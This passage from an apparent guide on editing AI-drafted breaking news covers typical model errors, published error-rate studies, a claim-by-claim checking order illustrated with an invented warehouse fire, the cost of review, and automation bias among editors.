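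His explanation is plausible because a person can easily make all these mistakes with a spreadsheet, so One Sheet is weak evidence about AI. But it does show how credit gets lost when a claim and its source's name are in separate cells, and a model that receives ten articles in one prompt has a similar problem. Copilot's answer about the Los Angeles fires is firmer evidence of AI making this error. It credited "an analysis by ZDFheute", the news service of the German broadcaster ZDF, with a finding that came from a researcher at Imperial College London.

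In a breaking story, the wrong credit can make weak evidence look strong. "CNN and the Washington Post report two deaths" implies that two newsrooms had their own sources, even if one of them never reported the deaths. When a sentence credits several outlets but has only one link, the editor should open the link and look for the claim. In the One Sheet item about Trump, Stelter's linked report did not mention the second Fox host.

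### Old facts, combined counts and lost qualifiers

A model can present an old fact as current because its training text predates the event, or because a search returns an article with no clear date. On 30 May 2025 the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Copilot who the pope was. Copilot named Francis, then added that he had died on 21 April. The answer probably drew on text from before and after his death, and nothing in the writing process ensured that the two sentences agreed. In June 2025 Copilot also told the Ukrainian broadcaster Suspilne that two NASA astronauts "are expected to return to Earth in February", although they were already back.

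An editor can look for words such as "remains", "currently" and "expected", and compare each one with the time of the newest source. Job titles need the same check, because ministers and police chiefs change. The risk of outdated details increases each time a newsroom updates a draft, since the model may rewrite the top at 3.20pm and leave "police are due to speak at 3pm" in the fifth paragraph.

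**Casualty counts** are harder to date and combine. EBU's journalists asked AI assistants how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. Even with sourcing faults excluded, 47% of the answers had a significant issue, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The earthquake was about two months old by then, so information was probably no longer scarce, but the web still held many earlier death tolls that had been correct when published.

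A model could add two tolls together, although EBU did not publish an example of this. The station had conflicting counts of one patient from the ambulance service and three from the hospital. If the ambulance patient was one of those three, a draft that reports four injured has counted someone twice. An editor or a simple program can notice the four because no source gives that number. A draft that says three and leaves out the ambulance report would pass that check, though a fourth patient may be in another hospital.

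Repetition may also affect which number a model reports. In *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026) argue that systems based on language models often smooth over disagreement and give too much space to the majority view. In their method, software represents each document's claims separately and combines them by a fixed rule, and a model only puts the result into words. Sufficiently large models could match this method when they combined the claims themselves, but not consistently. The study concerned opinions, where it is informative to know which view is most common, but a casualty count may be the most repeated only because more outlets copied it.

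An AI draft can also attach a correct number to the wrong group. In an answer to the BBC, ChatGPT wrote that there had been only seven human cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", but seven was the count for the UK alone. In a breaking story, the same error could present the number of people injured at one station as the total for the whole city. The editor therefore has to check both the number and what the source was counting.

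**Lost qualifiers** can change a story's meaning even when only a few words are cut. "Police are investigating whether there was an explosion" leaves the question open, while "police are investigating an explosion" implies that there was one and seems to give the police as the source. Models often shorten text, which can remove words that are essential to the meaning. The problem is worse in headlines because they have little room for qualifiers.

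The example is invented, but models do make this kind of mistake. *NTS-CoT* (2026), a study of AI-written news timelines, includes a case in which a system reported that the US Senate had voted to convict President Bill Clinton in 1999. The Senate had voted on whether to convict him, and it acquitted him. The system used Llama 3 8B, a small and now old model, and prompting the same model differently gave the right result.

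A chatbot can also present someone's position as fact. When Radio-Canada asked how Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot gave the White House's explanation as if it were undisputed, although several economists had rejected it. The same error in a police story would be dropping "police said" from a sentence about who fired first. An editor can mark every "whether", "may", "alleged" and "according to" in the source, then check that each one still applies to the same claim in the draft.

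Editors can also introduce errors through the prompt. An editor who asks for "four paragraphs on the explosion at the station" is telling the model that there was an explosion. If only smoke has been confirmed, "smoke at the station" would be safer. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models with questions about recent news that contained subtle false premises. Models that had answered 88–96% of normal questions correctly answered only 19–70% of these correctly, and the most easily misled one accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

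### Measured error rates

The EBU's journalists rated 2,709 chatbot answers to 30 questions and found at least one significant issue in 45% of them. Sourcing was a significant issue in 31% of answers, and accuracy, including the accuracy of quotes, in 20%. The answers date from late May and early June 2025 and came from free versions of the chatbots. ChatGPT used GPT-4o, and Google's chatbot used Gemini 2.5 Flash. In a sign of progress, the share of answers to the BBC's own questions with a significant issue had fallen from 51% to 37% in about six months.

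Suzgun and colleagues tested newer systems on more recent news. From 9 to 22 February 2026, they gave six chatbots with web search 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day. The chatbots answered 88.1% correctly overall. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest at 95.6%, while GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini scored 69.0%. The multiple-choice format made the task easier. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% when the researchers removed the answer options from one day's questions in April.

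A May 2026 study by the company Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of answers to election questions from ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so some of the errors it counted may be grading mistakes. The company also found that the most professional-looking answers were the most likely to contain buried mistakes, which editors who skim could miss.

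Summarising is closer to drafting than question answering is, because the model is given its source material. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. One of the five sets of documents required models to combine several texts, and others included scientific papers and European laws. Readers who did not know who wrote each summary ranked the human one above any given model's 66–90% of the time. Human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on a five-point scale for informativeness and faithfulness. GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence, so a model's summary can read more smoothly than a human's and still be less faithful to the source.

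None of these studies had a model draft a breaking story from posts. The question-answering figures probably overstate the risk of search errors in such drafts, because the chatbots had to find their own sources. In the BBC test, 71.5% of the 1,497 wrong answers occurred because the chatbot found nothing useful or found a different source with different details. A model that works only from posts an editor has checked can't make those errors.

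Drafting tools that can search the web can introduce sourcing errors. Chatbots tested on news questions did worst on those from the BBC's Hindi service, answering 79% correctly, and often relied on English sources instead of Hindi ones. One BBC article in Hindi gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, while English sources put it at 10–12%. When drafting a story about a local accident abroad, a tool could similarly replace the reporter's better figure with one from an English source.

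Other differences make drafting riskier than a single question. About 19% of the wrong answers, or 289, came from attaching a fact to the wrong entity, misreading a source, confusing times, dropping a qualifier or overriding the evidence. That is 2.3% of all 12,600 answers. Each question asked for one detail, but a four-paragraph story might contain 20. If each detail has a chance *p* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error among *n* details is

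1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With *p* at 2.3% and *n* at 20, the chance of at least one error is 37%. At 0.5% per detail, it is about 10%. Neither figure is an estimate for real drafts, since errors tend to cluster and the researchers chose details that were hard to guess. Still, they show how a model that gets almost every fact right can produce a faulty story quite often.

The BBC articles were also finished, whereas early posts often lack names, times and attributions, which leaves a model more gaps to fill. But developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the older percentages may be too high for current systems, even on the original tasks. Those percentages also describe text before any newsroom editing, whereas Russell and colleagues checked articles that newspapers had already published.

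## Checking a draft before publication

Comparing a draft with its sources reveals most of the errors a model introduces. An editor with a few minutes can't compare everything, so the order below begins with the claims that could do the most harm, those about who did what and who is hurt. Quotes come next, then numbers, places and times, then attribution, and last what the draft leaves out and how it frames the rest. This order is based on older newsroom rules, written mostly for human copy, and on the faults typical of AI drafts. It is not any single newsroom's procedure.

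### Reading the sources first

The editor should read the posts and statements before the draft. An editor who reads the draft first already has its version of events in mind, and will tend to search the posts for support and stop at the first thing that resembles it. If a draft about a railway station contains a police cordon that none of the posts mention, an editor who has just read the posts is more likely to notice.

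Reading in this order also helps with omissions. A claim-by-claim check starts from the sentences in the draft, so it can't find a fact the draft leaves out. Nils Hanson, an executive producer of the Swedish investigative programme Mission Investigate for 14 years, warns in a guide for GIJN that a story can contain only true facts and still mislead. He adds that only the reporter fully knows which facts went in. When a model drafts from posts, no reporter made that selection. An editor can ask the model why it dropped something, but the answer will be a plausible explanation, not a record of what happened. It is more reliable for the editor to list the few things a reader most needs to know, before opening the draft, and then check that each one is there.

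Ideally, the checker had no part in producing the draft, because the editor who chose the posts and wrote the prompt already has a theory of the event. Barnard Library's research guide *Misinformation* cites Brooke Borel, who wrote a handbook on fact-checking and compares the checker to a building inspector who arrives once the structure is finished. On a night shift there may be nobody else to check the draft, which makes it even more important to go back to the posts.

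### The order of the checks

Hanson checks the central and trickiest points first because people lose concentration during his sessions, which can last up to a day. This order makes even more sense when an editor has only three minutes, because someone who works from the top of the page and runs out of time leaves the last paragraph unchecked, even if it contains a central point.

**Identities and accusations** are the first things to check. The fact-checker Fergus McIntosh told the Columbia Journalism Review that he tends to begin by pulling out all the people in a piece. An editor can list the people in a four-paragraph draft in seconds, then find each one in a source. The source also has to connect that person to the age, job and act that the draft attributes to them.

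The draft must not overstate how far a case has progressed. Police can question someone without arresting them, and an arrest is not a charge. In its online handbook, Reuters (2008) tells its journalists not to present charges as a sign of guilt. A single verb can also add an accusation. In Hanson's example, saying that an employer "ignored the safety rules" implies a deliberate choice, while "did not follow the safety rules" states only what happened. If the editor can't confirm that the draft names the right person, the editor has to remove the name.

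**Deaths and injuries** need a named source and a time. The BBC's *Section 11*, an archived part of its editorial guidelines, says first casualty estimates are often wrong. When sources differ, it tells journalists to report the range or choose the source with the most authority, and to attribute the figure. A range makes sense only if the sources counted the same thing. *Breaking News*, older guidance for the BBC's news website, sometimes let the UK desk run a story from the Press Association news agency alone, but advised caution with a specific death toll until BBC material or a phone call had confirmed it. Such a call is even more necessary when a newsroom works from strangers' posts.

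The next step is to compare every **quote** with the original post or recording. Reuters lets its journalists delete a redundant word if the sense stays the same, and sometimes correct a grammatical error, but not reword a phrase. Its handbook also warns that if a French politician talks to an American newspaper, a reporter who translates the published quote back into French will almost certainly get the words wrong. A model that drafts in the speaker's own language from an English report is also translating the quote back, so the editor should find the original words or turn the quote into reported speech.

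Reading a draft carefully is no substitute for checking it against its sources. In 2024, the Cody Enterprise in Wyoming published copy that a new reporter had produced with AI, including false quotes. One article, about a parade, included a sentence about how its structure put the most critical information first. The paper's editor wrote that he had "failed to catch" the AI copy and the quotes, Fortune (2024) reported. A closer reading might have caught the sentence about structure, but to catch the quotes he would have needed to check the reporter's notes or call the people quoted.

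For **numbers, places and times**, the *Accuracy Checklist for Journalists*, from BusinessJournalism.org, has reporters print the story, put a ruler under each line and underline every fact. They then check, for example, whether the numbers add up and whether "millions" should be "billions". Few people will print a breaking story, but highlighting each fact on the screen also slows the reader down.

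Editors need to check which place a name refers to, as well as its spelling. Press Gazette's *Robot local news reporter confuses Enfield, Connecticut, with North London* describes a story on London News North, one of 15 British local sites with the same owner, about a school becoming apartments for older people in Enfield. The school was in Enfield, Connecticut, and the story appeared to come from a Connecticut newspaper. A sister site in Liverpool, home of the Anfield football ground, covered a permit for a mill in Utah because the company was called Anfield Energy. The owner's terms state that professional editors or journalists approve all material. If anyone read these stories, they can't have looked closely at the sources. The Liverpool story had a link to a mining website.

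An editor checks **attribution** by confirming who said each thing. Reuters forbids its journalists to cite "sources" when they have only one, so an editor who sees "witnesses said" should count the witnesses. The BBC asks its journalists to attribute claims they can't corroborate (*Section 3*, on accuracy). But attribution doesn't make every claim safe to print. "A social-media user said the driver was drunk" can accurately describe a post and still ruin the driver's reputation. In many countries, a publisher can also be liable for repeating someone else's false accusation.

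The editor then checks the draft for omissions against the list of things readers need. The editor can ask one of Hanson's questions, whether the public would be disappointed if they knew what the newsroom had left out. A missing denial is serious because it can make an accusation look undisputed.

A story's framing is often in the phrases that connect its facts. Nieman Reports describes how the managing editor Amanda Bennett practised "prosecutorial editing", examining a story's "connective tissue", the phrases that assume a motive or a cause, as closely as the facts. Models write these phrases fluently, but the phrases rarely have a source of their own. The last check is for other places where the same claim appears. Hanson reminds editors to carry each correction over to graphics, and an AI drafting tool may also have produced a headline, a push alert and a social post from the uncorrected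 text.

### Two readers at Cleveland.com

At Cleveland.com, two people check an AI draft before publication. Joshua Newman, hired in January 2026 as the newsroom's AI rewrite specialist, uses an in-house version of ChatGPT to turn reporters' material into articles, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). He then checks the text, and so does the reporter who supplied the material. The reporter's review comes last, according to The Spokesman-Review.

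This order makes sense because Newman can see whether the draft matches the notes, but only the reporter can tell whether the notes were clear and whether the mayor was joking. The desk has found that AI is most likely to get quotes wrong, and the reporter heard them and may have a recording. Newman prompted the model and the reporter gathered the facts, so neither is a building inspector in Borel's sense, and either could miss something an outsider would question.

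Leila Atassi, the editor who oversees the desk, told CJR that errors do come up but that none had reached publication. This is the newsroom's own claim, made when the desk had been working for only about six weeks, and a newsroom cannot count errors that it missed and no reader reported. Convulsions' *AI Didn't Write This* quotes a February letter in which Quinn was just as confident: "We fact-check everything. Editors review it."

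The routine failed in at least one respect in September 2026, when the site published an AI-assisted story about a county law director's resignation under the name of Kaitlin Durbin, a government reporter who was on her honeymoon. According to Futurism's *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper of Slapping Her Name on an AI* (2026), she wrote on X that she "did not write or review a word of it". Dynamics of Writing's *The Cleveland Plain Dealer’s AI department co-opted a staffer’s byline* (2026) reproduces a reply in which Quinn called the byline "a simple mistake, the result of a miscommunication between a couple of editors". The site removed her name and added a correction.

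Nobody has shown that the facts in the story were wrong, and another reporter may have checked them. But the person readers would have thought responsible for the text had never seen it. Publishing software could prevent this by not adding a reporter's name until that reporter approves the final version.

The blog's writer, who teaches journalism, thought the story read like a pasted press release. If it was one, there may have been no reporter with their own notes, and a second reader could have checked the draft only against the document the model had used. Drafts made from posts have the same weakness. In these cases, the second check is most useful if the second reader calls someone at the scene.

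### A warehouse fire, claim by claim

Everything in this example is invented. At 18:50 on a Tuesday, an editor has six posts about a fire and has already confirmed who runs each account.

| Time | Account | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 18:04 | Priya Nair, passer-by | "Massive fire at the Kestrel warehouse, Dock Road. Flames coming through the roof" (with video) |
| 18:12 | Northgate Fire Service | "Eight engines are at a warehouse fire on Dock Road. If you live nearby, please keep your windows closed." |
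| 18:20 | Northgate Ambulance Service | "Our crews have taken two people from Dock Road to hospital." |
| 18:31 | Tom Avery, warehouse worker | "Alarm went and we all walked out. Couldn't see much for the smoke by the end" |
| 18:38 | Northgate General Hospital | "We are treating three people from the Dock Road fire. None has life-threatening injuries." |
| 18:45 | Inspector Karen Dunn | "34-year-old arrested over the Dock Road fire. We are investigating possible arson." |

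The model returns this draft:

> **Five hurt in Northgate warehouse fire**
>
> Police have arrested Karen Dunn, 34, over a fire at a warehouse on Dock Road in Northgate on Tuesday evening. Five people are in hospital, but none has life-threatening injuries. Flames came through the roof of the Kestrel warehouse, and eight fire engines are at the scene. The arrest came less than an hour after a passer-by posted video of the blaze at 18:04. Tom Avery, who works at the warehouse, said that staff left the building when the alarm sounded. "We ran for our lives and couldn't see a thing for the smoke," he said. Northgate General Hospital is treating the injured. Police are investigating an arson attack.

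The draft reads well but contains four errors and leaves out something that people near the fire need to know. The editor, who read the posts before the draft, checks the most harmful problems first.

| Claim in the draft | What the posts show | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Police have arrested Karen Dunn, 34 | Dunn is the inspector who announced the arrest, and her post names no suspect | **Cut** the name, **change** to "a 34-year-old" and **attribute** to police |
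| Police are investigating an arson attack | They are investigating *possible* arson | **Change**, restoring "possible" |
| Five people are hurt and in hospital | The ambulance service took two people and the hospital is treating three, but nobody reports five | **Change** to three, in the headline too, and **attribute** to the hospital |
| None has life-threatening injuries | The hospital said so about its three patients | **Keep**, next to the hospital's figure |
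| "We ran for our lives and couldn't see a thing for the smoke" | Avery wrote that they walked out and couldn't see much | **Cut** for now |
| A warehouse fire on Dock Road, with eight engines | The fire service said so | **Keep** |
| Flames came through the roof of the Kestrel warehouse | A passer-by's video shows flames, but only her caption names the building | **Attribute** the flames to the video or **cut** them, and **cut** "Kestrel" until someone confirms it |
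| The arrest came less than an hour after the video | The times are right, but the sentence hints that police solved the case quickly | **Cut** |
| *Missing from the draft* | The fire service asked people nearby to keep their windows closed | **Add** |

The model's worst error is naming a police officer as the suspect in the crime she was investigating. The error is easy to miss because the name, the age and the arrest all appear in the same post, though the post doesn't give the suspect's sex.

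As in the station story, the ambulance service's patients may be among the hospital's three. "Two or three" would also be wrong, because the hospital and the ambulance service were counting different things. The hospital's figure is the best available, and a call to the ambulance service would establish whether its patients went elsewhere.

The editor could restore Avery's exact words instead of cutting them. They add little that the other posts don't cover, though, and someone who reaches him by phone can ask what he saw and get a better quote. The shorter version can run now:

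> **Three in hospital after Northgate warehouse fire**
>
> Three people are in hospital after a fire at a warehouse on Dock Road, Northgate General Hospital said. None has life-threatening injuries.
>
> The fire service has eight engines at the scene and is asking people who live nearby to keep their windows closed.
>
> Police said they had arrested a 34-year-old over the fire and were investigating possible arson.
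>
> The fire service has not yet said whether everyone is out of the building.

The editor added the last sentence because the posts don't answer the most important question. Avery's "we all walked out" doesn't settle it, because he can vouch only for the people he saw. Under older guidance, BBC journalists should also be clear about what they don't know as well as what they do. The editor should check the fire service's account again before publishing, since the added sentence could go out of date at any moment.

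### Publish, hold or run part of it

The warehouse story could run in part because the fire service had confirmed the main event. The following proposed rules, which draw on BBC and Reuters practice, cover other cases. A small newsroom would have to adapt them.

| Situation | Decision | Who may make it |
|---|---|---|
| Checked sources support every claim, and none could seriously harm anyone | Publish | The editor on duty |
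| Checked sources support the main event but not all the details | Publish the confirmed facts and state what is unknown | The editor on duty |
| The draft accuses an identifiable person, or names someone who has died | Cut that part unless a second person approves it | A senior editor who has opened the sources |
| A claim may be defamatory or in contempt of court | Hold that claim and run the rest if it makes sense alone | A senior editor, on a lawyer's advice |
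| No checked source supports the main event | Hold the story | Any editor |

Any editor should be able to hold a story or cut a claim without permission, but publishing the most harmful claims should require a second approval. Being too cautious may delay a story by some minutes, while publishing a false accusation can get someone fired. BBC staff who plan to rely on a single unnamed source for a serious allegation must refer the plan to the director of editorial policy and standards. Reuters has a special authorisation procedure for stories with one anonymous source. An accusation from an account whose owner is unidentified also comes from an unnamed source, so a duty editor couldn't publish it alone under either rule.

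The editor on duty can cut most doubtful details without a referral, because the story works without them. Another reader can help check the claims that stay. At the fact-checking site PolitiFact, two more editors later read each piece to look for holes, one of its editors told Poynter. Extra readers help less if they see only the finished text, since a second editor who hasn't opened Inspector Dunn's post is no more likely to spot the mistake than the first.

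A draft is worth checking with a lawyer when it accuses someone, identifies a person whom a court order may protect, or goes into detail about a suspect. If the lawyer doesn't answer, the editor leaves the claim out. Sky News' *Editorial Guidelines* (2023) have separate chapters on defamation, "live libels", contempt, and privacy. In the UK, contempt law restricts reporting as soon as police make an arrest, which is why the warehouse story gives only the suspect's age and the reason for the arrest.

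While a story is on hold, someone should be trying to settle it. The older BBC guidance says that with rolling news, journalists can't sit and wait for a second source and "must find one". The editor should write down the open question, who is calling whom, and when to decide again. If the calls don't confirm the claim, it is no better supported than before, even if three rival sites have published it by then. Reuters tells its journalists that it is better to be late than wrong, and that they should consider before publishing how they would withstand a challenge or a denial.

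The editor can answer a challenge much more easily with a record. At The Walrus, fact-checkers preserve the sources, documents and method behind each fact they have confirmed or corrected. For an AI draft, the newsroom should keep:

- saved copies of the posts and statements, with their times
- the prompt, the name of the model and the untouched draft
- the published version, with the changes marked
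- the name of whoever checked each high-risk claim, and the source they opened
- any call, referral or legal advice, and who approved publication

Software can save most of this automatically, leaving the editor to type a line or two. For the warehouse fire, the note might read: "18:53. Removed Karen Dunn, who is the police officer, not the suspect. Used hospital's figure of three. Ambulance service not answering, trying again at 19:00." A colleague who takes over at seven will know why the name is gone and won't put it back when the model includes it in the next update.

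## What review costs and how many errors get through

Checking the warehouse draft claim by claim would take an editor several minutes. The model's writing costs almost nothing, so the editor's time is most of the cost of an AI draft, and few newsrooms know how much of that time they use. For *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*, Trattner (2026) asked three Norwegian news organisations what it takes to keep a person checking AI output. None had measured it, though one editor was willing to estimate. Trattner, who directs a media research centre at the University of Bergen, discloses that two of the organisations help to fund the centre and that he is preparing a grant application with the third.

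### Checking a summary in Norway

VG, the country's largest newspaper, publishes about 200 articles a day. For each one, a model suggests a headline, search terms and similar details, and a second model checks them. A journalist then checks the suggestions that pass, and in some newsrooms an editor does too. VG's owner, Schibsted, helps run the system. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six of the first model's attempts across all the newsrooms that use it. The error rate may be very different, because the second model could have rejected good headlines and passed bad ones. Trattner doesn't report how often either happened.

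The regional daily Bergens Tidende uses AI to write short versions of finished stories, but not the stories themselves. Its development editor estimated that the reporter who wrote the story needs between a few seconds and two minutes to check the short version, and that an editor needs another minute or two. Writing it by hand would take the reporter three to five minutes. If an editor would have checked a handwritten version anyway, using AI saves one to five minutes per story. The paper publishes 15 to 20 of its own stories a day, so the newsroom saves between 15 minutes and an hour and 40 minutes daily.

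The same editor estimated that about one short version in ten needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing main point. He said these summaries, which are made from stories a reporter has just finished, "almost never" contained hallucinations. A member of Schibsted's AI unit told Trattner that hallucinations were "surprisingly common", but she was talking about AI content in general. The Financial Times' product director similarly said at a conference in March 2025 that nobody had needed to change a fact in the newspaper's AI summaries in several months, according to the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2025* (2025).

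In Social Europe's *AI Didn’t Take Our Jobs. It Turned Them Into Checking*, Trattner describes an earlier failure. In September 2023, an AI-generated summary in VG reported that someone had shot the footballer Erling Haaland. The article was about a photo shoot in which he played a Viking, and the model got one word wrong. Anyone who had read the article would have caught the error in seconds. At the papers Trattner works with, an editor now reads every summary before publication.

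### Why strangers' posts take longer to check

The reporter at Bergens Tidende can check the summary quickly because they already know what it should contain. But nobody in the newsroom knows what caused the smoke at the railway station, so the editor has to find out by opening posts, comparing times and phoning the fire service before judging whether the draft is right.

If the station draft contains 12 claims and tracing each to its source takes 20 seconds, the tracing takes four minutes. A two-minute call brings the check to six minutes, if someone answers. These numbers are invented, and they are probably low for posts by authors the newsroom doesn't know.

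Office workers face a similar problem when a colleague sends them AI output. Trattner cites a survey in which 1,150 US employees reported spending nearly two hours on each piece of AI work that looked finished but wasn't. The hours are self-reported and the documents were longer than a news summary, but the recipients, like editors, had to work out what a correct version would look like before they could fix anything.

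Checking time limits how much a faster model can help. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, an analysis of how to measure the time AI saves, expresses the limit as a ratio. If a task takes H minutes by hand, and the AI version requires P minutes of prompting, L of waiting and V of checking, the work can speed up by a factor of at most

H / (P + L + V).

An editor who could write the station story in 12 minutes works at most 1.6 times as fast with the model if prompting takes one minute, waiting half a minute and checking six minutes. If the model answered instantly, the editor would still work at most 1.7 times as fast.

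Claims about time saved often count only the writer's time. For example, in a column quoted by The Spokesman-Review, Chris Quinn reports that reporters at the Plain Dealer gain an extra working day a week. A full account would subtract the hours that the AI rewrite specialist and the editors spend on the drafts.

### How much two newsrooms changed their drafts

Estimates from editors depend on what they notice and are willing to share. *Breaking News: Case Studies of Generative AI's Use in Journalism* (Brigham, Gao and colleagues, 2024) instead examined some drafts directly, using WildChat, a public collection of about 650,000 conversations between volunteers and two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those models are now very old, so the study describes early practice.

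The researchers picked out conversations that contained at least four types of personal information. In these, they found users asking the model for articles for two outlets, one in southern California and one in a small Mediterranean country. They then searched the full collection for place names connected with the outlets, and searched the outlets' websites for articles that closely resembled the model's output. This gave them 111 published articles, along with the conversations used to draft them.

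To measure how much of a draft survived, they used a score called ROUGE-L. Software finds the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the number of words in the draft. Take this invented pair:

- Draft: "Police have closed the station after an explosion"
- Published: "Police have closed the station after reports of smoke"

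Six of the draft's eight words appear in the same order in the published version, so the score is 6/8, or 0.75. The median for the real articles was 0.62, so about three-fifths of the words in a typical draft reached the website in their original order.

Brigham and colleagues reasonably concluded that people had edited the drafts only lightly, but light editing can follow a thorough check. The editor in the example removed the one dangerous claim, and the overlap was still 0.75. An editor who traced every fact and found no errors would have no reason to change a word, and even rewriting every sentence for style could easily leave a wrong death toll in place. The matching method also skews the scores upward, because heavily rewritten articles are harder to recognise and rejected drafts have no published version.

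The Californian outlet published 48 of its 79 articles the day after the conversation with the model, and the other outlet published 19 of its 32 on the same day. An editor could have checked the drafts carefully in that time or not checked them at all, so the dates don't settle how much review took place either. The inputs are more worrying, because at least 18% were articles by other news organisations, and one user told the model "do not make it obvious you are taking information from them". Even a perfect comparison between that draft and its input would only confirm that the model had copied correctly.

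### Errors in an election quiz

For *The GenAI Catch-22*, Reisjå and Løvlie (2026) followed the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and the newspapers VG and Dagbladet from January to November 2025, a period that included Norway's parliamentary election. They interviewed the people doing the checking: four managers responsible for AI, before and after the vote, and five journalists who had worked on online quizzes and guides that help voters choose a party. Reisjå is an NRK journalist and was on study leave at the time.

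TV2's election quiz was not breaking news, but its accuracy mattered because people completed it 918,000 times in an election with 3.2 million votes. TV2 gave the work to a student intern, who used AI tools to search and summarise the party programmes. She asked follow-up questions when an answer looked wrong, but did not always do so when it looked right. The quiz had four or five errors, which she attributed to her incomplete checking or to problems of definition. She said she would have preferred to do the work by hand if she had had time.

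A colleague who covers economics caught another fault before publication. The AI had put the phrase "working capital" into a question, and the colleague recognised it as an argument used by opponents of the wealth tax. The intern had no reason to question the phrase because it looked normal to someone who didn't follow economic policy.

The most experienced quiz maker in the study, at NRK, used AI the least. He found serious errors in its suggestions and decided that correcting them took longer than doing the work himself. By then NRK had already added parties and questions because it expected AI to save time, and he was left with "an insane amount of work". His case and the intern's differ in their tools and in too many other ways for a clean comparison. But an expert who finds AI slow may be noticing more errors that need fixing.

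The "Catch-22" of the title is that newsrooms need expert staff to catch AI errors, while relying on AI gives staff fewer chances to become experts. This is plausible and resembles the worry about training beginners at the Plain Dealer, but interviews over ten months could not show whether anyone's skills had declined. A Dagbladet journalist gave some evidence on the other side, saying that AI drafts of stories based on other outlets' reporting left him more time for his own projects. His manager said those drafts were usually very good and that reporters "fix it a bit" before posting. Nobody counted the errors in these drafts, which are the closest thing in the study to AI-drafted breaking news.

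Colleagues at Dagbladet had checked the quiz before publication, but the journalist who made it didn't know whether they had used AI to do so. If they had, the newsroom may have had less independent checking than it thought.

### Why people accept faulty output

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake, which *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) calls errors of commission and omission. An editor makes an error of commission by approving the invented cordon at the station, and an error of omission by failing to notice that the warehouse draft left out the advice to close windows.

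*The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (Wang, Lua and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence involving journalists. For 14 weeks, five journalism students turned published articles into short TikTok videos, usually with a tool that used GPT-4 to draft the script. A researcher acting as editor reviewed the first version of all 26 videos and traced 11 of the 15 major faults and 15 of the 19 minor ones to the AI. The students had spoken these lines on camera, so they can't have overlooked them by skimming. When she asked why they had kept odd phrases, a typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK."

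These numbers need some caution because most of the faults concerned tone, length or clarity, such as a cheerful script about homelessness, rather than accuracy. The students also used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos, which gave the AI many chances to introduce faults. But they said they rewrote about half of each script and still let the faults through, so the amount of editing doesn't show how carefully someone checked. Two professional television journalists in a shorter study accepted similar flaws. The editor, who had not drafted the scripts, caught what the students missed, which supports having a second reader.

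A larger experiment tested management consultants on a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Lijo gives these results:

| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants who used AI worked faster but were wrong more often, even when they had been given an overview of prompting. Lijo calculates that the AI saved time overall only if someone could correct each extra wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. A newsroom that names the wrong suspect will spend far longer than that dealing with the consequences. He also points out that the consultants may have checked little because they had little at stake, so trust in the model may be only part of the explanation.

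*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested how time pressure, a constant in breaking news, affects medical experts working with AI. They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their answer. In 560 assessments with AI, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, correcting a mistake in 29 cases and replacing a right answer with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 are about 7% of all the assessments, including ones where the AI was right, so the rate when it was wrong must have been higher. Time pressure did not change the 7% rate but seemed to make the resulting mistakes larger. The data were too thin for more than descriptive statistics. Some experts gave up a right answer even though they had formed their own view before seeing the AI's, as an editor does by reading the posts before the draft.

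Trattner argues in his Social Europe essay that better tools could make editors worse at catching errors. An editor who finds nothing wrong in a month of summaries keeps reading but stops expecting errors, and will probably miss the rare one that appears. He compares this with airline pilots, whom US regulators urged in 2013 to fly by hand more often because automation had eroded their skills. The comparison is sensible, but he has no measurements from a newsroom.

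None of these studies tested editors of breaking news, so the catch rate for such editors, meaning the share of faulty drafts whose faults a review finds before publication, is unknown. That rate can't be estimated from the errors that Russell and colleagues found in 41% of articles with an AI label, because nobody knows how many of those articles were faulty before editing, or whether anyone reviewed them at all.

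### Counting the errors that get through

A newsroom can still work out what different catch rates would mean. If it produces N drafts, a share q of them are faulty and reviewers catch a share c of the faulty ones, the number of faulty stories it publishes is

N × q × (1 − c).

If 10% of 200 drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 80% of those, they catch 16 of the 20 faulty drafts, and the other four are published. All the numbers in this section are illustrative, and a tired editor on a night shift may catch fewer than 80%.

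How many errors editors catch depends on how much time they have for each draft. If 30 drafts arrive every hour and each takes six minutes to review, the work fully occupies three editors, who can keep up only if the drafts arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. Two editors can clear only 20 drafts an hour, so the queue grows by ten every hour. After three hours, 30 drafts are waiting, and a new one will wait an hour and a half for review, by which time its casualty figures will probably be out of date.

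Few newsrooms would let that happen. The editors would be more likely to read faster, and Lijo's model gives some idea of the price. He treats checking as a search in which the chance of finding a fault within V minutes is

1 − e^(−V/κ),

where κ is the average time it takes to find a fault that is there. If six minutes gives a catch rate of 80%, κ is about 3.7 minutes. The table shows what happens if the editors keep up with 30 drafts an hour whatever their number.

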